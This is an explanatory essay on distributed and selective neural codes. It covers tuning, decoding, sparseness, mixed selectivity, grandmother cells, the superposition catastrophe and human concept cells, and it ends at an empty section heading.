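# Distributed and selective neural codes, and why single units cannot be read alone when conditions share them

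## What makes a neural code distributed or selective

A neural code is the relation between the activity of a network of neurons, biological or artificial, and the things that activity represents. Neuroscientists have long debated where real codes fall between two idealized extremes. In a selective code, each neuron represents one thing, so a cell might fire at the sight of a particular face and at nothing else. In a distributed code, a face corresponds to a pattern over many cells, each of which also takes part in the patterns for other faces. The difference matters when researchers record neurons one at a time, because a single active cell identifies the face under a selective code but only narrows the possibilities under a distributed one, sometimes not by much. Identifying the face from a distributed code requires considering many cells together. The same question arises for artificial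 networks, although researchers can record all of their neurons at once.

### Units, tuning and decoders

A unit is one recorded nerve cell or one artificial neuron. Nerve cells send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, and experimenters usually summarize a cell's activity as its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. An artificial neuron's activity is a number. The network usually computes it by multiplying each of the neuron's inputs by a learned weight, adding the results, and passing the sum through a simple function. A condition is whatever an observer wants to read out from the activity, such as a picture, a word, a stage in a task, or a class like "dog".

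A unit's tuning profile is its average activity in each of many conditions. Rolls and Treves (2011), in *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain*, describe a typical profile from a cell in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a region late in the visual pathway. The experimenters showed the monkey 68 pictures, 23 of faces and 45 of other things. With no picture on the screen, the cell fired at about 20 spikes per second. It fired fastest for three faces in profile and moderately faster than at rest for some other faces. The remaining pictures had little effect or lowered the rate slightly below its resting level. "Face cell" is a fair name for this unit, but a moderate rate on a single trial is not enough to tell which face the monkey saw.

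A decoder is a rule, usually fitted to data, that infers the condition from the activity of one unit (single-unit decoding) or many units together (population decoding). The most common population decoder is a linear readout, which multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Neuroscientists like it partly because a receiving nerve cell could do much the same, with its synapses as the weights. However, Rolls (2016) reports in *Cortical coding* that a simple weighted-sum decoder extracted about 40 per cent less information about faces than a statistically optimal one. A successful decoder shows only that the activity contains information about the condition. To find out whether the rest of the brain or network uses that information, researchers need an intervention such as ablation, which means removing a unit or fixing its activity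 at zero or its mean.

### Two scales that are easy to confuse

A neural code is distributed when many units respond to each condition and each unit responds to many conditions. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* describes this as a many-to-many relation between concepts and neurons. Two numbers are therefore needed to describe a code, the number of units that respond to each condition and the number of conditions each unit responds to, because one can be high while the other is low.

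| Code | Conditions that one unit serves | Units that one condition uses |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per condition | One | One |
| Selective with spare copies | One | Many |
| Sparse distributed | Several or many | A small share of all units |
| Dense distributed | About half of all conditions | About half of all units |

Having many units respond to the same condition doesn't make a single unit harder to interpret. If 18,000 cells all respond to one person and to nobody else, any one of them identifies that person. A single unit is hard to interpret when it responds to many different conditions.

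The average number of conditions that turn on a unit constrains the average number of units that a condition turns on. If units are either on or off, the number of units times the average conditions per unit equals the number of conditions times the average units per condition, because both products count every pairing of a unit with a condition that turns it on. Suppose a network has 10,000 units and represents 5,000 conditions, each of which turns on 100 units. The code is sparse because only 1% of the units are active at once, yet the average unit responds to 50 conditions. With enough conditions, a very sparse code can be far from selective.

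Real cells have graded rates, so Rolls and Treves use a measure that does not need an on-off cut. For one unit tested on *S* conditions, with mean rate *r* for each,

*a* = (average of *r*)² / (average of *r*²).

For an on-off unit, *a* is the share of conditions that turn it on, which is 1/*S* for a perfectly selective unit and 0.5 for a dense code. In the experiment with the 68 pictures, a cell that responded to only one picture would score 1/68, or about 0.015, but the 14 cells averaged 0.65. The same formula, applied across units for one condition, measures how sparse the population is, and the two values tend to be close. For cells in the macaque hippocampus and 64 places around a room, the values were 0.34 by unit and 0.33 by population.

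Subtracting the resting rate lowered the average from 0.65 to 0.33 over all the pictures, though the corrected average was 0.60 over the faces alone. The average also leaves out the cells in the region that responded to none of the pictures, which Rolls notes were at least ten times as numerous. The recordings are good evidence that the responsive cells did not each stand for one picture, but much weaker evidence for any particular degree of sparseness. As Rolls concedes, they also cannot rule out a silent cell that would have responded to a single stimulus not in the set.

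Any claim that a unit is selective is relative to the conditions tested, and adding one more condition can overturn it. Selectivity also depends on the question asked. A unit that is active for every word beginning with the same two letters is perfectly selective for those opening letters but does not identify which word is present. Hinton treats this dependence as part of the definition of "distributed". Because every unit must represent something, the term describes a relation between units and the concepts an observer asks about.

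### Mixed selectivity and the choice of basis

Many conditions combine several variables, such as which picture an animal sees (*x*) and which task it must perform with that picture (*y*). A unit has pure selectivity if only one of these variables affects its activity, which might then be a constant plus a multiple of *x*. It has linear mixed selectivity if both variables affect it and their effects add, so that its activity is a constant plus a multiple of *x* plus a multiple of *y*. It has nonlinear mixed selectivity if the effect of the picture depends on the task, which in the simplest case adds a term proportional to *x* times *y*.

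*Neural population coding* (Panzeri, Macke and colleagues, 2015) explains why nonlinear mixing is useful. If all units are pure or linearly mixed, the population's patterns occupy fewer dimensions than there are units, and a linear readout cannot make some distinctions. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives a toy example. Suppose one unit stands for each letter, and a linear readout must accept the words *wig* and *leg* but reject *weg* and *lig*. To accept both words, the sum of the weights for w, i, l and e plus twice the weight for g must exceed twice the threshold. The two non-words contain the same letters between them, so rejecting both requires the same sum not to exceed twice the threshold, and no weights can meet both conditions. Adding one unit for w followed by i and another for l followed by e solves the problem. These units are nonlinearly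 mixed but also rather specific, which fits a remark by Panzeri and colleagues that sparse codes and nonlinear mixing can coexist and may even work best together.

Whether a code looks mixed or pure also depends on the axes used to describe it. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, pictures the joint activity of three cells as a point in a three-dimensional space, with one axis per cell. If the point never leaves a certain plane, two new axes describe it just as well. Such a set of axes is called a basis, and single units are one basis among many. Suppose unit A has activity *x* + *y* and unit B has *x* − *y*. Neither reveals *x* by itself, but their sum is 2*x*, so a code that is mixed in each unit is pure along a direction between the two unit axes. Networks may use more such directions than they have units, which researchers call superposition.

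Humphries describes two views of the axes, shared by many cells, that analysts use to describe population activity. On the weak view these axes are a convenience for the analyst, and on the strong view they are the real signal. If the strong view is right, a cell that fires before a mouse turns left is not "tuned" to left turns but contributes a lot to the population's path for turning left. Rolls and Treves start from the fact that nerve cells pass on their results by their own spikes, which is a reason to treat single units as a special basis. A similar reason applies to artificial neurons, because the function that follows the weighted sum usually acts on each one separately. Humphries suspects that both principles are at work in the brain. The measured number of dimensions does not decide between them, because it changes with the task, the length of the recording and the time step of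 the analysis.

### From gnostic units to distributed representations

The debate over selective and distributed codes predates recordings from single neurons. In 1890 William James imagined a "pontifical" cell to which consciousness attached, while in 1940 the physiologist Charles Sherrington described a "million-fold democracy" of cells. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a mechanism for the distributed view. He suggested that cells that repeatedly fire together strengthen their connections until they form an assembly that acts as a whole, and that one cell can belong to several assemblies at different times.

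The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski argued for a selective code in 1967. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that cells at successive stages of the visual pathway respond to increasingly complex shapes. Konorski extended the series to "gnostic" units, each responsible for one whole perception, such as a face or a hand. He proposed that these units were grouped into fields, and that destroying a field would abolish recognition of a category. *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002) traces this history. Gross's own laboratory, probably primed by Konorski's book, reported cells selective for hands and faces in monkeys soon after it appeared. These cells did not fit the strict idea of one unit per perception, because even the most selective face cells usually fired more weakly to a range of other faces.

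The term "grandmother cell" comes from a joke that Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. In it, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother and removes them from Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy still understands what a mother is but loses all notion of his own. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Because the story has thousands of cells for one person, it avoids the familiar objection that the death of a single cell would erase all memory of one's grandmother.

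Three years later, in *Single Units and Sensation*, Barlow proposed that sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. He suggested that perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level cells, each standing for an event about as complex as one a word denotes, and that a high firing rate means high certainty that the event is present. Rolls cites the paper as a speculation about grandmother cells, while Gross reads it as a criticism of them, because Barlow thought one cell was too few for a percept and proposed a group of "cardinal" cells instead. Gross's reading seems closer to the proposal, since the cells have narrow meanings but several are active for any one scene.

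Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, argues that "grandmother cell" never acquired a settled scientific meaning. It was unclear whether the cell should respond to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother, and whether it should respond to her voice as well as her face. Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, still defends the hypothesis that single neurons code for familiar people, objects and words, and complains that critics usually misrepresent it. *Grandmother cells* (2016), which criticises the hypothesis, points out that there are no reported patients who lost recognition of a single, highly familiar object. This is evidence against one cell per object, but much weaker evidence against thousands of cells per object scattered among those for other objects, since hardly any injury would damage just one set. The strongest recordings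 in favour of narrow tuning, from cells in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to one familiar person, came only in this century.

### What each code is good for

Hinton does not generally favor codes with one unit per condition, but he notes that they are easy to understand, build by hand, learn and link to a response. They also keep items apart. Suppose one group of units codes the horizontal position of a dot and another its vertical position. Two dots turn on two units in each group, and the activity does not show which horizontal position goes with which vertical one. This ambiguity is called the binding problem. A separate unit for every location removes it but requires many more units, because precision in a space of *k* dimensions grows only as the *k*th root of the number of units.

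The main argument for distributed codes is capacity. Twenty on-off units can mark only 20 conditions if each condition has its own unit, but they can form 2²⁰ patterns, about a million. Hinton and colleagues make the same point in terms of information. A unit that is on half the time conveys one bit, compared with about 0.08 bits for a unit that is on 1 per cent of the time. They also show that broad tuning can make a code more accurate. If *n* units each respond to a zone of radius *r* in *k* dimensions, and the zones overlap, accuracy grows in proportion to *n* times *r* to the power *k* − 1. Doubling the radius in six dimensions therefore makes the code 32 times as accurate. This works only while the things to be represented are far apart, because the patterns for things close together blur into one another.

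Rolls reports that one inferior temporal cell gave on average 0.34 bits of the 4.32 bits needed to identify which of 20 faces a monkey saw, and that the information rose roughly in proportion to the number of cells. If that continued, the number of distinguishable faces would grow exponentially with the number of cells. With only 20 faces, the information soon reaches its 4.32-bit maximum, so exponential growth for large sets of faces is an extrapolation.

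Distributed codes also generalize without an added mechanism. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections of all the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network's predictions about gorillas change too. If the two animals had separate units, learning about chimpanzees would not affect predictions about gorillas unless the designer added a process to spread activity between the units.

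The same authors ran a simulation to test tolerance of damage. Their network linked 20 three-letter strings to randomly chosen sets of meaning units through 20 intermediate units, each of which took part in many words. After long training, it produced the right meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. Removing one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words rather than deleting one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors. In 83 of these it produced the exact meaning of another word, a confusion that is avoided when each word has its own unit.

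Sparse distributed codes are meant to combine some advantages of dense and selective codes. Rolls and Treves compare how the codes perform in an associative memory, a network that recalls a whole pattern from part of it. If each unit has *C* inputs, the network can store on the order of *C* patterns with a dense code, and on the order of *C* divided by *a* log₂(1/*a*) with a sparse one, where *a* is the sparseness. As *a* falls, the network can store more patterns, but each holds less information. The network can still recall a pattern from a fragment and tolerate damage, whereas by their account it loses both abilities with one unit per condition.

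## Eight conditions coded in different ways: a worked example

Suppose a network represents eight conditions, each a picture of a single shape that is a square or a circle, red or green, and large or small. All eight are equally likely. Let *x*₁ be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, *x*₂ be +1 for red and −1 for green, and *x*₃ be +1 for large and −1 for small. Each unit is either on (+1) or off (−1) and always responds the same way to a given picture, so there is no noise yet. With so few conditions, we can work out by hand what can be learned from a single unit under different codes.

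### One unit per picture or one unit per attribute

In a condition code, each of eight units responds to a different picture. In an attribute code, three units carry *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, so one is on for squares, one for red shapes and one for large shapes. An observer who reads all the units can identify the picture under either code.

Information theory provides a measure of what one unit reveals. If the answer to a yes/no question is "yes" with probability *p*, the uncertainty about it, in bits, is

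*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

*H* is 1 for an even chance and 0 when the answer is certain. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, define the mutual information between a response and a stimulus as how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Without noise, the picture determines whether a unit is on, so the unit's information about which picture is present is *H* of the share of pictures that turn it on. A unit in the condition code is on for one picture in eight and carries *H*(1/8) = 0.54 bits. A unit in the attribute code is on for half of them and carries 1 bit, nearly twice as much.

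The ranking reverses if the observer only wants to know whether one particular picture, say the large red square, is present. In the condition code, that picture's own unit removes all 0.54 bits of the initial uncertainty. In the attribute code, the unit for squares is on half the time. When it is on, any of the four square pictures could be present, so the chance of a large red square rises from 1/8 to 1/4, which leaves *H*(1/4) = 0.81 bits of uncertainty. When it is off, the large red square is ruled out and no uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.41 bits, so the unit supplies only 0.14 bits. Its precision for the large red square, meaning how often that picture is present when the unit is on, is 1/4, compared with 1 for the dedicated unit.

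So the attribute code is selective for attributes but distributed for pictures. *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland's reply to an earlier defence of grandmother cells by Bowers, describes the same pattern in a well-known model of reading, where one layer of units is selective for letters but distributed for words.

They also doubt that anyone can draw up a final list of conditions. A unit for toast would respond identically to toast from different breads, and a separate unit for each bread would still respond identically however the toast was sliced or buttered. In the condition code, adding striped and plain versions of every shape would reduce each unit's precision from 1 to 1/2.

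### Units that carry products

A different code replaces the three attribute units with units A, B and C. Unit A carries *x*₁*x*₂, so it is on for red squares and green circles. Unit B carries *x*₂*x*₃, so it is on for large red shapes and small green ones. Unit C carries *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. All three have purely nonlinear mixed selectivity, meaning that none responds to any attribute on its own.

Each unit in this product code is still on for four of the eight pictures. It carries 1 bit about which picture is present and 0.14 bits about any particular picture, as in the attribute code. But it carries no information about shape, color or size individually. Half of the pictures that turn on unit A are squares, half are red and half are large, and the same is true of the pictures that turn it off. An experimenter who tested the units one at a time for these attributes would conclude that all three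 units were untuned.

The population still fully encodes the attributes. Multiplying B by C gives *x*₁, because *x*₂ and *x*₃ each appear twice and the square of ±1 is 1. The shape is therefore a square exactly when B and C agree. Similarly, A times C gives size, and the product of all three units gives color. No pair of units carries any information about color, so an observer who recorded only two of the three would find no sign that the population represented it.

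A linear readout cannot recover shape from these units, for the same reason that it could not accept *wig* and *leg* while rejecting *weg* and *lig*. With A fixed, the weighted sums for the two cases where B and C agree have the same total as the sums for the two cases where they disagree, so no weights can separate the two pairs. A linear readout can classify at most six of the eight pictures correctly. A failed linear readout is therefore weak evidence that information is missing from a population.

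### How many groupings a linear readout can make

There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort eight pictures into a "yes" group and a "no" group. The attribute code places each picture at a corner of a cube, and a linear readout slices the cube with a flat plane. To count the possible groupings, consider how many corners can lie on the "yes" side:

- There is one way to have no corners there and eight ways to have one.
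- Two corners must share an edge, which gives 12 ways.
- Three corners must form two edges that meet, which gives 24 ways.
- Four corners must be a face of the cube or a corner with its three neighbors, which gives 6 + 8 = 14 ways.

The counts for five to eight corners mirror those for three down to zero, so the total is 1 + 8 + 12 + 24 + 14 + 24 + 12 + 8 + 1 = 104. OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists the same number in its entry *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*. The next term is 1,882, so with four attributes a linear readout can make fewer than 3% of the 65,536 possible groupings.

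The product code also places the pictures at the corners of a cube, so it too allows 104 groupings. But it arranges the pictures differently, so the set of groupings is different and does not include the divisions by shape, color or size. The rearrangement also changes which pictures are neighbors. Changing a shape's color switches one unit in the attribute code but all three in the product code.

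With the condition code, all 256 groupings are possible. The readout gives a weight of 1 to the unit for each picture in the "yes" group and 0 to the others. All 256 are also possible with a code of seven units that carry every product: *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₁*x*₂, *x*₁*x*₃, *x*₂*x*₃ and *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. The sum of these seven values equals (1 + *x*₁)(1 + *x*₂)(1 + *x*₃) − 1, which is 7 for the large red square and −1 for every other picture. Changing the signs of the weights can pick out any other picture instead, and adding such readouts together can give any grouping. Each picture has its own direction across the seven units, although no unit has a precision above 1/4 for any picture.

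| Code | Units | Bits per unit about which picture | Bits per unit about one picture | Precision for one picture | Linear groupings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 8 | 0.54 | 0.54 (its own) | 1 | 256 |
| Attribute | 3 | 1 | 0.14 | 1/4 | 104 |
| Product | 3 | 1 | 0.14 | 1/4 | 104 |
| All seven products | 7 | 1 | 0.14 | 1/4 | 256 |

The first and last codes in the table are rotations of each other, apart from a change of scale and origin. Any two pictures differ in exactly two units of the condition code and exactly four units of the seven-product code, so the patterns within each code are all equally far apart.

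Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, study a family of codes for *K* attributes with *n* values each, in which each unit responds to one combination of *O* values. The number of units is the number of ways to choose *O* attributes from *K*, times *n* to the power *O*. If the codes use equal energy for firing, the squared distance between the two closest patterns is proportional to *O*/*K*. The greater this distance, the more noise it takes to turn one pattern into another. For the eight pictures, using one unit per full combination instead of one per attribute value triples the squared distance and raises the number of units from six to eight. The increase is much larger for six attributes with ten values each, from 60 units without mixing to a million with full mixing.

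In this terminology, the condition code is the most mixed code of all, even though its single units are the easiest to read. Johnston and colleagues also note that rotating a code preserves the distances between its patterns, even if almost every unit then responds to every stimulus. Resistance to noise comes from how the patterns are arranged, so it is no reason to expect that single units will be readable.

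### Two patterns at once

Sharing units increases capacity even when the code is sparse. If a network has 100 units and each condition activates five of them, there are 75,287,520 possible patterns. Each unit is active in 5% of these, or 3,764,376 patterns. If all the patterns were in use and equally likely, a unit's precision for any one condition that activates it would be about one in 3.8 million.

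A code that uses five active units for each condition becomes ambiguous when two conditions occur together. Suppose one turns on units 1 to 5 and another turns on units 6 to 10. The ten active units contain 252 complete five-unit patterns, so 250 absent conditions look just as present as the two real ones. Knowing that exactly two conditions are present does not reveal which two, because ten units can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. This ambiguity is called the superposition catastrophe, a term that researchers trace to a 1986 paper by Christoph von der Malsburg. It concerns several patterns being active at once, whereas superposition in trained networks means having more features than units. Conditions can share units without superposition in this second sense, as the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. The attribute code, for instance,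 shares three units among eight pictures but needs only three perpendicular directions.

The binding problem is one example of the superposition catastrophe. Garagnani (2024), in *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks*, argues that the ambiguity is general, because any pattern of graded activity is the sum of infinitely many pairs of other patterns. That is true if every conceivable pattern might stand for something, but a network that uses a limited set of patterns can rule out most of the pairs. The ambiguity therefore depends on how many patterns the network uses, how much they overlap and how many are active together.

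Suppose that only 1,000 of the 75 million patterns, chosen at random, stand for conditions. When two of these patterns are active, the chance that all the units of a third are also on is about 0.3%. When seven are active, about 30 units are on, and on average two absent conditions appear to be present.

Choosing patterns so that any two share at most one unit does better still. An absent condition can then have at most four of its five units on while four other conditions are active, so a decoder that requires all five makes no mistakes with up to four conditions at once. Such a set can have at most 495 patterns, because each pattern uses ten of the 4,950 pairs of units and no two patterns can share a pair. A simple construction reaches 361 patterns. Each unit in use then serves 19 conditions, so no single unit can be read alone.

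### Do networks need selective units to hold several items?

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues argue in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) that the superposition catastrophe explains why some cells in the cortex are so selective. They trained a recurrent network, which can retain earlier inputs by feeding its activity back to itself, to hold several words at once. Single units came to represent letters or words, and more units did so as the number of words increased.

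In the experiment, which Martin (2021) describes in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, a network with 200 hidden units (units between its input and output) had to name all the three-letter words in a list, in any order. The experimenters measured a unit's selectivity for a letter by taking its lowest activity for any word containing the letter and subtracting its highest activity for any word without it. They called a unit selective if the difference exceeded 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a vocabulary of 300 words, the network learned no selective letter units when words came singly, an average of six with lists of three, and 28 with lists of five or seven. However, it recalled only about 20% of the seven-word lists correctly, so many of the selective units came from a network that got most of its lists wrong.

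A follow-up paper, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015), tested whether such networks could also recall words they had never seen. The network now had to repeat lists in order, after training on either 30 or 300 of 1,000 possible words. With 30 words, it developed no selective units and failed almost completely on lists of new words. The small vocabulary was not the only cause, because a network trained on the same 30 words one at a time got 81% of new words right. The researchers suggest that the network resolved ambiguous blends by guessing familiar words, which helps with familiar lists but hurts with new ones. With 300 words, the network developed 14 units with a selectivity above 0.5, each for a different letter, and recalled new words nearly as well as familiar ones. The share of units active for a given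 word fell only from 20% to 14%, so the networks differed much more in selectivity than in sparseness.

Bowers and colleagues then removed selective units one at a time, including weaker ones with scores as low as 0.1. On average, the network failed on 25% of the words containing the unit's letter and on almost none of the others. The effect varied widely between units, and high selectivity made a unit easy to read without reliably making it necessary. Removing one unit for the letter *i*, with a selectivity of 0.42, caused the network to fail on every word containing that letter, while removing another *i* unit, with a selectivity of 0.99, caused no errors. Redundant units explain some cases like the second but not all, since the network also worked without its only unit for *x*.

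Martin could not reproduce the 2014 result. No unit in his trained networks reached a score of 0.5, and longer lists did not produce more selective units. He also trained LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what each unit stores and forgets. They recalled 98% of seven-word lists from the 300-word vocabulary, far more than the original network, but none of their units met even his looser criteria for selectivity. Some weak selectivity did not come from learning. Untrained networks with the large random starting weights of the original study had about as many weakly selective units as trained ones, and one of their units scored 0.498.

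This does not quite refute the original finding, because networks with settings closest to the original ones failed to learn in Martin's software, and he did not repeat the 2015 test with new words. But the LSTMs do refute the stronger claim that selective units are the only way for a network to hold several items. Garagnani adds that both teams trained their networks on combinations of words, so neither tested the ability that matters most for thought, which is combining things learned separately. A person who has learned about apples and cars separately can think of them together the first time.

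Researchers have proposed several other ways around the catastrophe:

- **Taking turns.** If the cells for one item fire together at one moment and those for another item fire at the next, the patterns never blend. Bowers and colleagues reply that this avoids the problem rather than solving it.
- **Storage in connections.** Some models of memory store a list in the strengths of connections and reactivate one item at a time. This too prevents the patterns from blending.
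- **Units for small combinations.** Cer and O’Reilly propose units that respond to simple conjunctions, such as "triangular and green". Each unit can serve several conjunctions and each object uses many units, so the binding of features is itself distributed.
- **Groups with little overlap.** Garagnani reports that networks with brain-like wiring and Hebb's learning rule form cell assemblies whose most active members do not overlap. The evidence comes from simulations.

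All four allow conditions to share units to some degree. The last comes closest to a selective code with spare copies, because a strongly active cell would belong to only one assembly.

### Noise is a different problem

A unit can also be hard to read because its activity varies even when the condition stays the same. Suppose two conditions are equally likely, the unit's noise is normally distributed, and its average activity differs between the conditions by *d*′ standard deviations of that noise. The best single-unit decoder sets its threshold halfway between the two averages. If *d*′ is 0.2, it is right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

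Adding up the responses of many such units helps if their noise is independent. The difference between the conditions grows with the number of units, *N*, but the noise grows only with √*N*, so *d*′ is multiplied by √*N*. A hundred units have a combined *d*′ of 2, which is enough to identify the condition correctly 84% of the time. Kriegeskorte and Wei give a corresponding rule for Fisher information, which measures how precisely a population encodes small changes in a stimulus. If the noise is independent, the population's Fisher information is the sum of its units' Fisher information.

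Real cells often share some of their noise, for instance because they receive common inputs. If the correlation between the noise of any two units is *ρ* and all of them prefer the same condition, the combined value for an equally weighted sum is

*d*′√*N* / √(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

With *ρ* = 0.1, accuracy with the hundred units is only 62%, about the same as with nine independent ones. Recording more units hardly helps, because the formula levels off at *d*′/√*ρ*, which keeps accuracy below 62.5%. But if half of the units prefer one condition and half the other, subtracting one group from the other cancels the shared noise, and accuracy rises to about 85%, slightly better than with independent noise. How much information a population loses therefore depends on its tuning as well as on the correlation.

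Repeating a condition reduces ambiguity caused by noise but not ambiguity caused by sharing. Averaging a noisy unit over 100 repetitions raises its accuracy from 54% to 84%, provided the noise is independent across repetitions. The unit that responds to squares still has a precision of 1/4 for the large red square after any number of repetitions, so the observer needs to record units with different tuning. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe an example in ordinary sensory cells. A cell tuned to edge orientation responds equally to edges tilted by the same angle to either side of its preferred orientation, and a second cell with a different preferred orientation can resolve the ambiguity.

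### Rare conditions and the choice of cut

Even a reliable unit can have low precision if its condition is rare. Suppose a condition is present in 1% of inputs, and a unit responds to 90% of those inputs and 5% of the others. Among 10,000 inputs, the condition is present in 100, and the unit responds to 90 of them. It also responds to 495 of the remaining 9,900. Its precision is 90/585, or about 15%.

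The unit's precision depends heavily on the mix of inputs. In a test where the concept is present half the time, the same unit has a precision of 95%. An experimenter using such a balanced set could reasonably call it a detector for the concept, while someone looking at its activity on ordinary inputs would find that it is usually active for something else. To reach 90% precision at the concept's natural frequency, the unit would have to respond to no more than about 0.1% of inputs without the concept.

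The unit is still useful despite its low precision. Its activity multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 18. If such units have independent false alarms, precision rises to about 77% when two are active together and 98% when three are. The gain is smaller if the false alarms tend to coincide, much as with correlated noise.

For units with graded activity, precision also depends on how much activity counts as "on". *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) describes a model of reading with one unit for each of about 30,000 words. The unit for "dog" responds most strongly to that word, but also responds above its baseline to similar words such as "log" and "fog". Units typically respond above baseline to about 50 words. If those words were equally common and any response above baseline counted, a unit's precision would be 2%. Counting only responses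 as strong as the one to the unit's own word would raise its precision to 100%. Bowers uses this example to warn against inferring a distributed code from the number of things that activate a cell.

A unit with a precision of 15% may thus respond reliably to six or seven equally common concepts, it may be a decent detector for one rare concept, or the cut may be too low. Sorting the other inputs that activate the unit helps to distinguish these cases. If the unit is shared, those inputs fall into a few recognizable groups, and if the cut is too low, they mostly produce weak responses. In a brain, repeating the inputs shows whether noise causes the false alarms. Most artificial networks give the same activity for the same input, so their false alarms must come from the code or from the observer's choice of concept and cut.

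## Concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe

Concept cells are neurons that fire when someone sees a particular person, place or object in almost any picture, and sometimes when they read its name. Researchers have found them in the human medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and amygdala and is needed to remember events. They are the strongest evidence for selective units in the brain. How much an observer can learn from one cell depends on how many other concepts activate it and whether its firing changes with the task.

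### How researchers find the cells

Researchers can record single cells in people only when medical treatment allows it. If drugs do not control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons may implant electrodes for a week or more to find where the seizures start. Clinical needs alone determine where the electrodes go. Microwires extending a few millimeters from the electrode tips pick up the spikes of nearby cells, and software sorts these spikes by shape. A group of spikes that seems to come from one cell is called a single unit, and a group that may come from several neighboring cells is called a multi-unit. Most studies count both, although a multi-unit can respond to two people simply because it contains two cells that each respond to one of them.

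Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded units in eight patients for *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. In a screening session, they showed about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, including some chosen after an interview with the patient. Each picture appeared six times for one second. In a later session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had activated at least one unit. A unit counted as responsive to a picture if it fired at least two spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared and this activity was more than five standard deviations above its resting average.

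Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average. The researchers then tested whether a unit's activity distinguished all pictures of one person or thing from the rest. They measured the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms as the threshold for "active" changes. This area equals the probability that a random picture of that person or thing evokes more activity than a random other picture. A unit passed if its area was larger than for each of 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures.

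Fifty-one units passed, with a median area of 0.94. Thirty-eight responded most to a person, six to a landmark, five to an animal and two to a kind of food. One hippocampal unit fired for all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and for none of the other 80, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired for Halle Berry in photographs, in a drawing, in her Catwoman costume and as a written name. A multi-unit fired for both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house, so its activity followed what the patient believed the picture showed.

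These examples are exceptional, since the 51 units make up about 5% of those recorded, and eight of the 51 responded to two different people or things. A unit with the median area under the ROC curve, 0.94, can also still produce many false alarms, because pictures of other things greatly outnumber pictures of the preferred one.

### How many concepts activate one cell

A test with pictures of 14 people and objects cannot reveal everything that activates a cell. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues therefore used the number of units and pictures that produced responses to estimate the share of all concepts that activates a typical cell. The share that made the observed results likely was about 0.5%. If an adult can recognize 10,000 to 30,000 things, one cell would respond to 50 to 150 of them. In *Sparse but not 'grandmother-cell'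 coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008), Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues estimated that fewer than two million of the region's more than one billion cells respond to a given concept, or about 0.2%. The share of concepts that activate a cell and the share of cells that respond to a concept should be equal on average, so the gap between the two estimates gives some idea of how rough they are.

The 2005 data suggest a similar range. Thirteen percent of the units responded to at least one picture, and those units responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average, so the average over all units was about 0.4%. This may be too high for concepts in general, because the pictures showed familiar things and the electrodes miss cells that hardly ever fire. The strict response criterion could also make the estimate too low, because it leaves out weak responses.

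Experimenters can easily mistake a cell that responds to a hundred concepts for a cell that responds to one. Suppose each cell responds to 100 out of 20,000 concepts. In a screening set of 94 pictures, a given cell would respond to none of them 62% of the time. Among the cells that did respond, nearly 80% would respond to exactly one picture. If all 100 of such a cell's concepts were equally common in daily life, only 1% of its responses there would be to the concept the experimenters had found.

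Cells probably differ widely in how many things they respond to, so an average of 100 may describe few of them. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, showed the same 100 pictures to 25 patients and recorded 4,917 units. Only 785 units, or 16%, responded to any picture. Of these, 57% of those in the hippocampus and 43% of those in the amygdala responded to just one. If every cell had the same chance of responding to every picture, and 84% of cells responded to none, more than 90% of the rest would respond to exactly one. The recorded cells were less selective than that. Some of the extra responses came from related pictures, since the set contained ten examples from each of ten categories, but a minority of cells probably also respond to many things while others respond to very few.

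### Why their discoverers reject the term "grandmother cell"

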